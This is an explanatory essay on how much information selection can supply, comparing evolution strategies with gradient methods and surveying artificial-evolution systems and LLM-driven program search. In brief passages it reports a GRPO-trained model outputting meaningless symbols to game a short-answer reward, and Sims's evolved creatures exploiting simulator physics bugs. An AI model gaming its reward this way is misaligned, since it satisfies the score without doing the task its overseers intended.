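A program can test and replace a whole population in seconds, while a human generation takes more than twenty years. But the speed of a search also depends on how much each generation gains, and faster hardware doesn't raise the limits on that gain.

If a programmer makes k variants of a design and keeps the best one, selection contributes at most log2(k) bits of information, which is enough to identify one variant out of k. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Keeping the best of 2 gives at most 1 bit, and keeping the best of 1,024 gives at most 10.

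If selection has to supply all of the 1,000 bits that must be right in a design, keeping the best of 1,024 variants gains at most 10 bits per round, so the search takes at least 100 rounds and about 102,000 tests. With about a million variants per round, the maximum gain doubles to 20 bits, and the search could finish in 50 rounds but would need 52 million tests. Keeping the better of two variants could in principle succeed with only 2,000 tests, spread over 1,000 rounds. Larger populations therefore save rounds but need many more tests. Real searches need more than these minimums, because most choices supply less than the maximum information. A search can do better only if the variation isn't blind, for instance if a language model proposes the changes and so supplies some of the information itself.

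### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders measure progress in the trait itself rather than in bits. Their standard formula, the breeder's equation, is:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between the chosen parents' average for a trait and the whole population's average. Heritability is the share of the trait's variation that parents reliably pass on. The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

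Suppose a herd averages 8,000 litres of milk per cow per year, and the farmer breeds only from animals that average 9,000. The selection differential is 1,000 litres. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation will average 8,300 litres. The other 700 litres of the parents' advantage came from feed, luck and combinations of genes that the offspring don't inherit intact. A noisy test has the same effect in a computer search, because part of a winner's high score is luck that its copies won't repeat.

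Stricter selection raises the differential, but with diminishing returns. For a trait that follows a bell curve, the figures are:

| Share kept | Maximum information per choice (bits) | Selection differential (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 2.67 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.37 |

Testing 500 times as many candidates for each survivor brings only about four times the gain. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that beyond some point, stricter selection increases the immediate gain but reduces the long-term gain, because the population loses the diversity that later selection needs.

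### Sexual and asexual populations

Biologists have disagreed about how these limits apply to a whole species. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first derived in 1995. Under this limit, if each pair has n offspring, the species can gain at most about log2(n/2) bits per generation in the long run. Eight offspring per pair would allow 2 bits. This is the same rule as keeping 1 in k, because in a stable population two of the n offspring replace their parents.

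Worden counts only information that appears in the organism's body or behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. The immune system, the skeleton and every other trait share the total gained each generation, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. At twenty years per generation, that is less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, over the past 2 million years. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what mammalian brains already had.

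The physicist David MacKay got a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones, as in Mitchell's toy example of a genetic algorithm. The population doubles in each generation, and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of the square root of G bits with sexual recombination.

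The square root comes from the variation in the number of good bits. In a population of random genomes, that number averages G/2, with a standard deviation of half the square root of G. Keeping the better half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations. If G is 100 million, Worden's rough figure for the human genome, the standard deviation is 5,000 and the first generation gains about 4,000 good bits.

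Recombination lets selection repeat this gain. In an asexual population, good bits that arise in different family lines can't be combined, and the lines compete until one replaces the others. The survivors then differ only by new mutations, which are mostly harmful once most bits are good. Shuffling the parents' genomes renews the variation that selection acts on, although it doesn't raise the average, as the toy example showed.

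Worden rejects the assumption that fitness adds up in this way. A protein's folding is not a sum of separate contributions from its parts, and a chain of chemical reactions can fail if a single enzyme does. The chain is the weaker example, because only the ranking of individuals matters in MacKay's model, and multiplying contributions ranks individuals the same way as adding their logarithms, provided none is zero. MacKay also found the same rate when fitness included products of pairs of bits. The protein example is more serious, because when an advantage depends on a particular combination of many genes, recombination can break up that combination as well as create it.

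Hledík and colleagues derived a more general bound that accounts for much of the disagreement. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what they would be without it. Fixing one DNA letter out of four possibilities counts as two bits. Their bound is:

gain per generation ≤ m × N × C

N is the population size, and m is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 if selection acts on both parents. C measures the variation in fitness. It is the sum, over all types, of x × w × log2(w), where x is the type's share of the population and w is its fitness relative to the average. If only the best 1 in k reproduce, and do so equally, C is log2(k). The bound therefore applies the simple limit to every choice of a parent, instead of once to the whole population. A sexual population of 2,500 in which the better half breeds could gain at most 5,000 bits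 per generation, so the bound allows rates like MacKay's.

Populations come close to the bound only when selection on each gene is weak. In an asexual population of 100, for example, a useful mutation carried by one individual has a 1 per cent chance of taking over by luck, so making it certain to take over gains log2(100), or 6.6 bits. A breeder could do this in one generation by letting only the carrier reproduce, but then the choice of parent for each of the 100 offspring conveys the same information. Weak selection over many generations can gain up to 100 times as much information for the same total variation in fitness. According to Hledík and colleagues, the earlier limits were so much stricter because their derivations left out chance.

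They also illustrate the bound with human-scale numbers. With an effective population of 10,000 and C at 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation, so a million generations would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions probably reversed some of the gains.

### The mutation limit

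Selection also has to preserve its gains against copying errors. Suppose the best genome has L positions that must all be correct, and each is miscopied with probability μ. The chance of a perfect copy is about e^(−Lμ). If the best type leaves w times as many offspring as its rivals, it can persist only if w × e^(−Lμ) > 1, or L < ln(w)/μ. Beyond this length, the best type disappears even though it is still the fittest. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, following work by the chemist Manfred Eigen in 1971.

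For a program of 10,000 bits with one error per thousand bits copied, only about one copy in 22,000 is perfect. The program would need to leave more than 22,000 times as many offspring as its rivals to survive unchanged.

The essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applies both limits to mammals. It puts the maximum gain at one bit per generation and the error rate at about 10^-8 per DNA letter. It argues that most selection goes into repairing damage. With a twofold advantage, the formula gives a limit of about 70 million letters, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. The essay suggests that evolution probably reached its limit within a hundred million generations of the first multicellular organisms.

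The results of Hledík and colleagues cast doubt on that conclusion. They simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, free recombination and a slight advantage for the better version of each gene. Each gene stored only 0.088 bits, but the population maintained 88 bits in total with very little variation in fitness. It held about 50 times as much information per unit of fitness variation as strong selection on single genes would. In similar simulations without recombination, populations maintained less information for the same variation in fitness, and such populations have an upper limit on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is. How much information real genomes hold is still an open question.

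A programmer can largely avoid the mutation limit, because a computer can keep an exact copy of the best candidate. A mutation rate that is too high still wastes tests, because almost all the new variants will be damaged.

### What selection can learn efficiently

A limit in bits doesn't show whether small improvements lead to the answer. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) addressed this by treating evolution as a form of learning. In Valiant's model, an organism responds to conditions with yes or no, and each set of conditions has an ideal response. The organism scores +1 for the ideal response and −1 otherwise, and its performance is its average score over the conditions it meets.

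In each generation the organism produces a limited number of mutants, each tested on a limited sample of conditions. Selection picks at random among the mutants that did measurably better than the organism or, if there are none, among those that did about equally well. A class of ideal behaviours is "evolvable" if this process almost always gets as close as desired to perfect performance from any starting point, using numbers of mutants, tests and generations that grow only polynomially. They may grow like a fixed power of the problem's size and the required accuracy, but may not double with every added input.

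Valiant showed that simple conjunctions, such as "respond if A, C and F are all present", are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. A rule that includes some of the right conditions already does better than chance, so selection can favour it and then improve it.

Parity rules, such as "respond if an odd number of these particular inputs are on", are not evolvable. With 100 inputs, there are about 10^30 possible sets of inputs that the rule could depend on. If all combinations of on and off inputs are equally common, every wrong set agrees with the right one exactly half the time, so a mutant that has 49 of 50 inputs right scores no better than a random guess. A program given individual examples with their correct answers can treat them as equations and usually find the rule from little more than 100 of them.

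Valiant proved more generally that anything evolvable can be learned from averages over examples, without seeing the examples themselves. Parity can't be learned efficiently this way. But ordinary gradient descent also averages over examples and has trouble with parity, so the result doesn't show that gradients are better. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, found many more evolutionary algorithms that work in Valiant's model when squared error measures performance, which suggests selection is more versatile than the first results implied.

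### Evolution strategies

Gradient descent has its largest advantage in networks with many parameters. The form of selection that researchers most often compare with it there is evolution strategies, which adds random noise to the parameters many times and moves them towards the versions that scored well. The update is:

new θ = θ + α × (1/(Nσ)) × (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N)

Here θ is the list of parameters and N is the number of noisy versions. Each ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, one for each parameter, and σ sets the size of the noise. R is the score of the version with parameters θ + σε, usually after subtracting the average score, and α sets the step size. If versions with a higher value of some parameter tended to score well, the update raises that parameter.

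Each version changes every parameter at once but receives only one score, so the estimate of any one parameter's effect includes noise from the changes to all the others. If the score is linear in the parameters, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of versions. With a billion parameters and 30 versions, the error is nearly 6,000 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take about a billion versions.

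Gradient descent avoids this noise through backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error to calculate how each parameter affects the error on the current examples. This takes only about three times as much computation as running the network once. Some noise remains because the examples are a sample, but the calculation adds none.

The two methods nevertheless follow the same direction on average if the changes are small. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam and colleagues, 2021) studied a single network that undergoes random mutations, each accepted with a probability that depends on its effect on the error. As the mutations shrink towards zero, the process becomes gradient descent with random noise, and the average over many runs becomes gradient descent itself. In simulations, the two methods agreed approximately for mutations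 of ordinary size. The result covers one network rather than a competing population. It also doesn't show that the methods are equally fast, since a network that takes tiny random steps may need a very large number of them.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for evolution strategies. A random change to d parameters has a typical length of σ√d, so the noisy versions stay close to the original only if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as d grows. When it does, the average update approaches the gradient. With larger noise, the average update can differ from the gradient or grow without limit. The theorem describes an average over unlimited versions, so a small population still has the sampling error described above.

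### Tests on language models

That error made evolution strategies look hopeless for language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless used them to adjust all the parameters of seven existing models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 noisy versions of the model per update.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that sample answers and use gradient descent to make the better ones more likely. GRPO judges each answer against other answers to the same question. Every method had the same number of training evaluations. The reinforcement learning settings were tuned separately for each model, while evolution strategies used the same settings for all models. The table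 gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with GRPO using 30 answers per question.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
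| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The average improvement was 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies, 21.4 with GRPO and 17.9 with PPO. A second test rewarded the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. When trained with evolution strategies, it did not do this in any of four runs, even without the penalty.

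Qiu and colleagues suggest that 30 versions may be enough because fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic dimension", meaning changes in relatively few directions account for most of the improvement. The (d + 1)/N formula counts errors in every direction, including those that barely affect the score. A trained language model already has most of the abilities Countdown requires, so fine-tuning it is much easier than finding a billion parameters from scratch.

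The large lead reported for evolution strategies over reinforcement learning has not held up well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same evolution strategies code with a different implementation of GRPO. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 examples from each of several tasks. Evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO but did not clearly beat it on Countdown, where Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3 per cent for evolution strategies and 14.8 per cent for GRPO with the same Qwen model. Much of the original gap was probably due to how well GRPO was running. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also found that the two methods reached similar accuracy, although they changed the parameters in different ways.

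Abdi and colleagues also found that models trained with evolution strategies lost earlier abilities. In the test of short answers, however, Qiu and colleagues had found that these models stayed closer to their original behaviour than models trained with GRPO. The sampling error may explain the forgetting. Random changes that don't affect the Countdown score can still damage the model's other abilities, and training on that score doesn't correct the damage.

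Larger populations would reduce the error, but each noisy version normally needs as many random numbers as the network has parameters. Sarkar and colleagues developed a method called EGGROLL that needs far fewer. Most of a network's parameters are arranged in large matrices, and EGGROLL builds the noise for each matrix by multiplying two much thinner ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the simplest form of EGGROLL needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. In models with a billion parameters, this made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. Each update combines the noise from many versions, so it can be more complex than the noise in any one of them.

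On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model reached 35 per cent with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. RWKV-7's design needs little memory for each answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on a single chip, while GRPO could generate 64. The two methods performed about equally with Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design. EGGROLL also trained a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model that GRPO needed too much memory to train. The model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 7 to 33 per cent after 12 hours on 32 chips.

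Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the simplified noise adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance of the estimates in a matrix 4,096 wide, if the score responds roughly linearly to small changes. They also tested each random direction once instead of twice. Given equal time, their version did better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings and significantly worse in none, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. This improves on an earlier form of selection but doesn't change the comparison with gradients.

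### When to use selection instead of gradients

Backpropagation requires each step of a calculation to respond smoothly to small changes. Without some approximation, it can't pass through a call to an ordinary calculator or through arithmetic that rounds everything to whole numbers. Evolution strategies needs only a final score, so Sarkar and colleagues were able to use it to train a small language model that works entirely with 8-bit integers.

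Selection can also do well when the reward comes late. Reinforcement learning usually makes random choices at every token (a word or piece of a word), so if a 1,000-token answer turns out to be right, the method has to work out which choices helped. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, each noisy version of the model answered without further randomness, so the whole answer depended on one random draw. They cite a theoretical analysis in which the difficulty of exploring through actions grows with the fourth power of the task's length, while the difficulty of exploring through parameters grows with the square of the number of parameters. This favours evolution strategies on long tasks but counts against them for large networks, unless only a few directions in parameter space matter.

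The method is also easy to run on many computers at once. Each machine can test one version and send the others only its score, a single number. The others can recreate the noise used to make that version from a shared starting value for the random number generator. Training by gradients usually requires machines to exchange much larger sets of numbers.

These advantages are smaller in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. There, gradient descent gets a correct answer for every token, which can carry up to about 17 bits if there are 100,000 possible tokens. In fine-tuning on puzzles, marking a whole answer right or wrong gives at most one bit, whichever method uses it. This helps explain why selection can keep up with reinforcement learning but needs so much computation to learn from text.

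In a pretraining experiment by Sarkar and colleagues, an integer model trained by selection, with populations of up to 1,048,576, reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by plain gradient descent on equal batches of data. The largest population needed about 180 times as much computing time as the transformer. A population of two did far worse. Both models were tiny, and because their designs differed, the better score can't be credited to selection alone. Sarkar and colleagues see a use for the method where data is scarce and computing is plentiful, because a larger population can extract more from the same text.

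## What random mutation and selection have produced in software

Since around 1990, researchers have tried to find out what selection can build by letting programs and simulated bodies mutate at random. Some left the programs to compete for memory and processor time, and others scored each candidate on a task.

### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves. Its designer, the biologist Thomas Ray, hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animal appeared in a short time more than 500 million years ago. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explains that almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops a program from working. He therefore designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which programs are more likely to keep working after such a change.

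Ray wrote a single ancestor program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself, and put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The programs took turns on the processor. Once they filled about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper began to delete them, usually the oldest and those that had made the most errors first. Copying flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray set no task and gave no score, so a program's success depended only on how well it got itself copied.

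In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single flipped bit could turn a marker in the middle of the ancestor program into the marker for its end. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and produced offspring without a copying routine. Programs could run but not overwrite code in each other's memory, so these parasites reproduced by using their neighbours' copying routines. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died, which let the hosts recover.

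Ray had not programmed parasitism or the relationships that evolved after it. Programs 79 instructions long evolved resistance to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, copied themselves by capturing the processor time of any parasite that used their code, and drove the parasites extinct. Some later hyper-parasites could reproduce only beside similar programs, and 27-instruction cheats then evolved that exploited this dependence.

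Parasites also helped keep the population varied. In a test without mutation, Ray started with hosts of 20 sizes. Only 8 sizes remained without a parasite, compared with 15 when one was present.

Ray's longest run executed 2.86 billion instructions, which took about two days on the larger computers he used. In long runs that favoured neither large nor small programs, most programs stayed close to the ancestor's size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions. Two populations died out soon after their genomes grew even longer. The mutation rate had stayed the same while the genomes became about ten times longer, so these populations had probably reached the mutation limit.

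Much of what evolved in Tierra was either a way to copy with less computation or a way to exploit neighbouring programs. Nothing else affected reproduction, so a program that could also do arithmetic or solve a puzzle would have had no advantage.

### Avida and the EQU experiment

Avida is a similar system in which researchers can reward programs for performing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complex ability can evolve if most of its parts are useless on their own.

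The ability was a logic function called EQU, which reads two strings of 32 bits and outputs a one wherever they match and a zero wherever they differ. Avida's language has 26 instructions, and only one, nand, is a logic operation. It outputs a zero if both inputs are ones, and otherwise a one. EQU takes at least five nand operations, plus instructions to fetch the inputs, move them around and output the result. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for it had 19 instructions.

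Each population started with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but perform no logic function. They were 50 instructions long, and 35 of the instructions did nothing. Copying such a program introduced 0.225 mutations on average, and each run lasted for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. In the main experiment, nine logic functions earned extra processor time. The simplest two doubled a program's speed, and the reward doubled again with each further nand operation a function required, so EQU multiplied the speed by 32.

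Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more genomes than those in the first row. They tested 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million, because their programs tended to stay shorter and reproduce faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions, and without rewards for simpler functions, selection couldn't favor a program that was close to EQU over one that was nowhere near it. Valiant's parity rules are hard to evolve for the same reason.

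No single one of the eight simpler functions was essential for EQU to evolve. The 360 populations covered all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of them, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in at least one population in every group of ten.

Lenski and colleagues could also trace every mutation between the ancestor and a successful program. In one population, a single mutation produced EQU at the 111th change in the line of descent. But the function depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, since replacing any one of them with a blank destroyed it. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions, so most of the instructions EQU needed had evolved for other purposes.

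The mutation just before the one that produced EQU removed one of the simpler functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet when Lenski and colleagues reversed it, EQU disappeared. In 3 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. A hill climber that accepts only improvements would have rejected those mutations.

Biologists and computer scientists often call such intermediate stages stepping stones. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions that EQU could build on. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features should evolve only where simpler ones are useful. That is a good answer for biology, but to evolve an intelligent program, someone would need an environment that contains a suitable series of rewards. In Avida,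 people had worked out the series in advance for a function that they could write in 19 instructions.

### Evolved bodies and eyes

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved bodies made of blocks, together with the networks that moved their joints, in a physics simulation. He scored them on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. Each population had about 300 creatures, of which the best fifth survived each round, and a run of 100 generations took about three hours on a computer with 32 processors. The results included swimmers with flippers, water snakes, and walkers that hopped or crawled like inchworms. Sims found some of these designs hard to analyse. He had to guard against errors in the simulated physics, which the creatures would exploit. He also needed many separate runs to get this variety, because each population tended to converge on one design.

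Tiwary, Young and colleagues at MIT, Lund University and elsewhere have since evolved eyes in simulated agents (*What if eye...?*, 2025). They wanted to test hypotheses about why animals have different kinds of eye, which they can't do by re-running natural history. Each agent started with one eye that had a single photoreceptor and a 45-degree field of view.

The eyes evolved, while the agents learned their behaviour. The program produced 16 designs per generation. Each agent trained a new neural network by reinforcement learning for up to a million steps, and its average reward after training determined the fitness of its eyes. Most runs lasted 50 to 100 generations, and the results of the main runs were repeatable across five random starting points.

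The kind of eyes that evolved depended on the task. Agents that had to move quickly through a maze evolved seven small eyes spread around the body, each with four photoreceptors. Agents that had to find "food" among similar-looking "poison" evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 photoreceptors each.

Another experiment kept the second kind of eye and let only the pupil change. The pupil shrank almost to a pinhole, which sharpened the image but let in little light. After 30 generations, Tiwary and colleagues also let a transparent element in front of the photoreceptors change. Performance fell at first because the new shapes were random. The element then evolved into a focusing lens, so the pupil could be larger without blurring the image. By generation 130, the agents could reliably find the food.

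Selection found good eyes in a few thousand trials because people had made good eyes easy to describe. The genome could describe about 10^20 designs, but all of them were arrangements of eyes. It had separate settings for the number of eyes, their position, the pupil, and the shape and refractive index of the lens. Photoreceptors already worked, bodies were symmetrical, and every new eye came with its own small network for processing the image. The variation was also not entirely blind, because the search method adjusted later mutations according to which earlier ones had succeeded. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), which models colour vision in a similar way, presents its model as a test of hypotheses and not a literal replay of evolution, and the same caution applies here.

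### Why the novelty stops

Natural evolution has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years, a property researchers call open-endedness. Artificial evolutionary systems usually show a burst of adaptation and then stagnate, as *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) observes. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most still reach a plateau in complexity.

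Progress can stall because strict selection uses up the diversity that later progress needs. It can also stall because there is nothing left to learn in the environment. Once a walker can cross a flat floor perfectly, more generations on that floor won't produce one that can climb.

Competition can delay this, because each competitor's improvement gives the others a new problem to solve, as happened between Tierra's parasites and hosts. But usually only the opponents change, while the task stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics.

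It is also hard to tell when novelty has stopped, because almost any mutating system keeps producing new combinations. Under one proposal, described in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), changes that fit an existing model of the system count only as variation. An open-ended system must keep producing changes that require a new model, or even new concepts for building one. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions make researchers decide in advance what to measure, although open-ended systems should produce things that nobody anticipated. Researchers still do not fully agree on a definition of open-ended evolution, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), and some measures in a standard toolbox make sense only in Avida.

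### Rewarding novelty and keeping an archive

Novelty search counters the loss of variety by dropping the objective. The program records how earlier candidates behaved and selects new ones only for behaving differently. This can work better than rewarding progress. Suppose the exit of a maze is just behind a wall near the start. If the program rewards closeness to the exit, the population will fill up with robots pressed against the wall. Novelty search doesn't reward another robot for reaching the same place, so it keeps exploring. It succeeded on deceptive mazes of this kind and on two-legged walking.

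Novel behavior isn't always useful, so later methods select for both novelty and performance. Quality-diversity algorithms keep an archive with many niches and save the best candidate found for each. They also test whether the offspring of one niche do better in another. One such program evolved pictures that an image-recognition network would assign with confidence to particular classes of object. A good picture in one class often had ancestors in unrelated classes, and the search needed these intermediate steps. As in Avida, nobody could have picked out the useful intermediates by how closely they resembled the result.

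An archive still depends on a fixed set of problems, so a method called minimal criterion coevolution evolves mazes and maze-solving networks together. A maze may reproduce if at least one network can solve it, and a network may reproduce if it can solve at least one maze. The mazes became more complex, and the networks continued to solve them. But the method rejects a maze that is slightly too hard for every current network, even if one of them could soon learn to solve it. It also puts no pressure on a network to improve once it has solved a maze.

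### POET

POET was the attempt by Wang and colleagues to fix both faults. It pairs obstacle courses with simulated two-legged walkers and repeats three steps:

1. Change the courses whose walkers do well, and admit new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, preferring those that differ most from earlier courses.
2. Train each walker on its own course, using evolution strategies.
3. Test walkers on each other's courses from time to time, and replace a walker if a copy of another one does better.

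The first course is flat ground, and later ones have gaps, stumps, steps and rough surfaces. Each of the three main runs kept 20 courses active and took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

To see whether the detours mattered, Wang and colleagues took difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them. A walker needed a score of 230 to succeed. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rugged ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. Many of the walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, since falling over carried a large penalty.

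Wang and colleagues also tried a conventional curriculum that started on flat ground and made the obstacles gradually more like the target's. It often worked for the easiest group of targets but not for the two harder groups. This supports the view that useful intermediate steps can fall outside a direct progression toward the target.

But the comparison favours POET in two ways. All the targets were courses POET had already solved, so the results don't show that it would reach a target chosen in advance, which Wang and colleagues say it can't guarantee. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target, excluding the training POET used on its other branches.

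POET described each course with a handful of numbers, so it would eventually run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with small neural networks that can draw much more varied terrain. It also changed the test for novelty, so that a course counts as new if the walkers rank in a different order on it than on earlier courses. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first on a course with high stumps. This test doesn't depend on terrain, so in principle it can work for other kinds of task. The improved version produced a wider range of courses and walking styles, but its agents were still walkers on a two-dimensional track.

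### Recent work

*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026), a study of open-endedness, gave each living cell of a grid its own neural network with 44 parameters. Networks spread when a cell copied one from a living neighbour, with random changes. The larger experiments had 40,000 cells and ran for 1,000 generations, and the population sustained itself in 20 of 24 configurations. Settings that made the cells' visible states more varied made their networks less varied, and vice versa. These measurements cover survival and variety, but not whether the networks became more capable.

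*Hash Chemistry* (2026) searches for the simplest models in which evolution makes things more complex. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* proposes a food chain of learning programs, in which each consumes the outputs of others, so that the environment keeps changing. This resembles what happened in Tierra, but it is not yet evidence that the stagnation can be overcome.

The agents in *TerraLingua* are language models with no set objective. They can behave in far more ways than a program of 80 instructions, but they learned most of those behaviours from text written by people. Anything new they do is therefore weak evidence of what random mutation can produce.

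### What limits these systems

None of these systems has produced a generally capable agent. Even the most successful ones produced specialists, such as a program for nine logic functions or a walker for one kind of obstacle course.

The EQU experiment is the clearest evidence that the environment can limit what evolves, because the successful and unsuccessful populations differed only in their rewards. POET also supports this, since training on a varied set of courses succeeded where long training on a hard course failed.

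The representation also matters, because selection can produce only what the genome can describe, however long the search runs. Ray needed a new programming language before random changes could do anything useful, and POET needed a richer description of its courses before it could keep generating new ones. In the eye study, larger neural networks improved performance only if the eyes also became sharper.

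Most artificial evolutionary systems still stagnate, even though computers are many thousands of times faster than those Ray used. But all these experiments were tiny compared with natural evolution. Even if each of POET's 256 cores performed 10^11 FLOP per second, a ten-day run would use about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Grok 4's training run was about 25 million times larger, and Cotra's estimate for evolution is nearly 22 orders of magnitude larger than POET's run.

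The experiments therefore can't show how far blind variation would get in a rich environment and on nature's scale. At the scale researchers have tried, the environment seems to be the main limit, followed by the representation. Improving either would probably make computing power the main limit again, because a richer world takes more computation to simulate and a more flexible genome has more possible variants to search.

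## Evolutionary search with language models proposing the changes

Random changes break most ordinary programs, so Ray had to design a special language for Tierra before selection could do anything useful. Evolutionary program search avoids this problem by having a language model propose the changes. The model reads one or more programs from a population and writes new versions. An automatic test scores them, and the search builds on the best.

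Most programs a model writes will run. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model write 8,000 programs for planning cheap data transfers between cloud services. About 61 per cent ran and received a score, although many programs fail this task's checks. Many changes are also sensible, because the model was trained on text about standard algorithms and software libraries. It can also respond to an error message or a low score, which a random mutation can't do.

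Whoever writes the prompt can supply further knowledge. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran the search program ShinkaEvolve on a problem of packing circles into a square. The program matched its developers' published result in all three runs with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints about good packings, but in only one of three runs with a plain description of the problem.

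### One cycle of the search

Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A person writes a description of the task, a simple starting program that outputs the circles, and an evaluator that checks for overlaps and adds up the radii. Each cycle then has six steps:

1. The search keeps an archive of earlier programs and their scores. Many systems divide it into niches, or into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange good programs.
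2. It chooses a parent from the archive. Programs with higher scores usually have a better chance, and some systems also favour unusual programs or those with few offspring.
3. It writes a prompt containing the task description, the parent's code and score, and often a few other good programs.
4. The language model returns an edit or a complete new program. It might change one number, or replace a fixed grid of circles with a numerical optimiser.
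5. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the result.
6. The new program enters the archive if it meets the archive's rule, for example by being the best in its niche.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a well-known system of this kind, and calls the evaluator the fitness function. People choose this function, so the process is artificial selection. It differs from a genetic algorithm in step 4.

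### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023. It evolved a single short function, usually 10 to 20 lines long, and needed millions of samples from small language models. It found new constructions in extremal combinatorics, which studies how large a structure can be while avoiding some pattern. It also found a new rule for online bin packing, in which a program must fit items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible.

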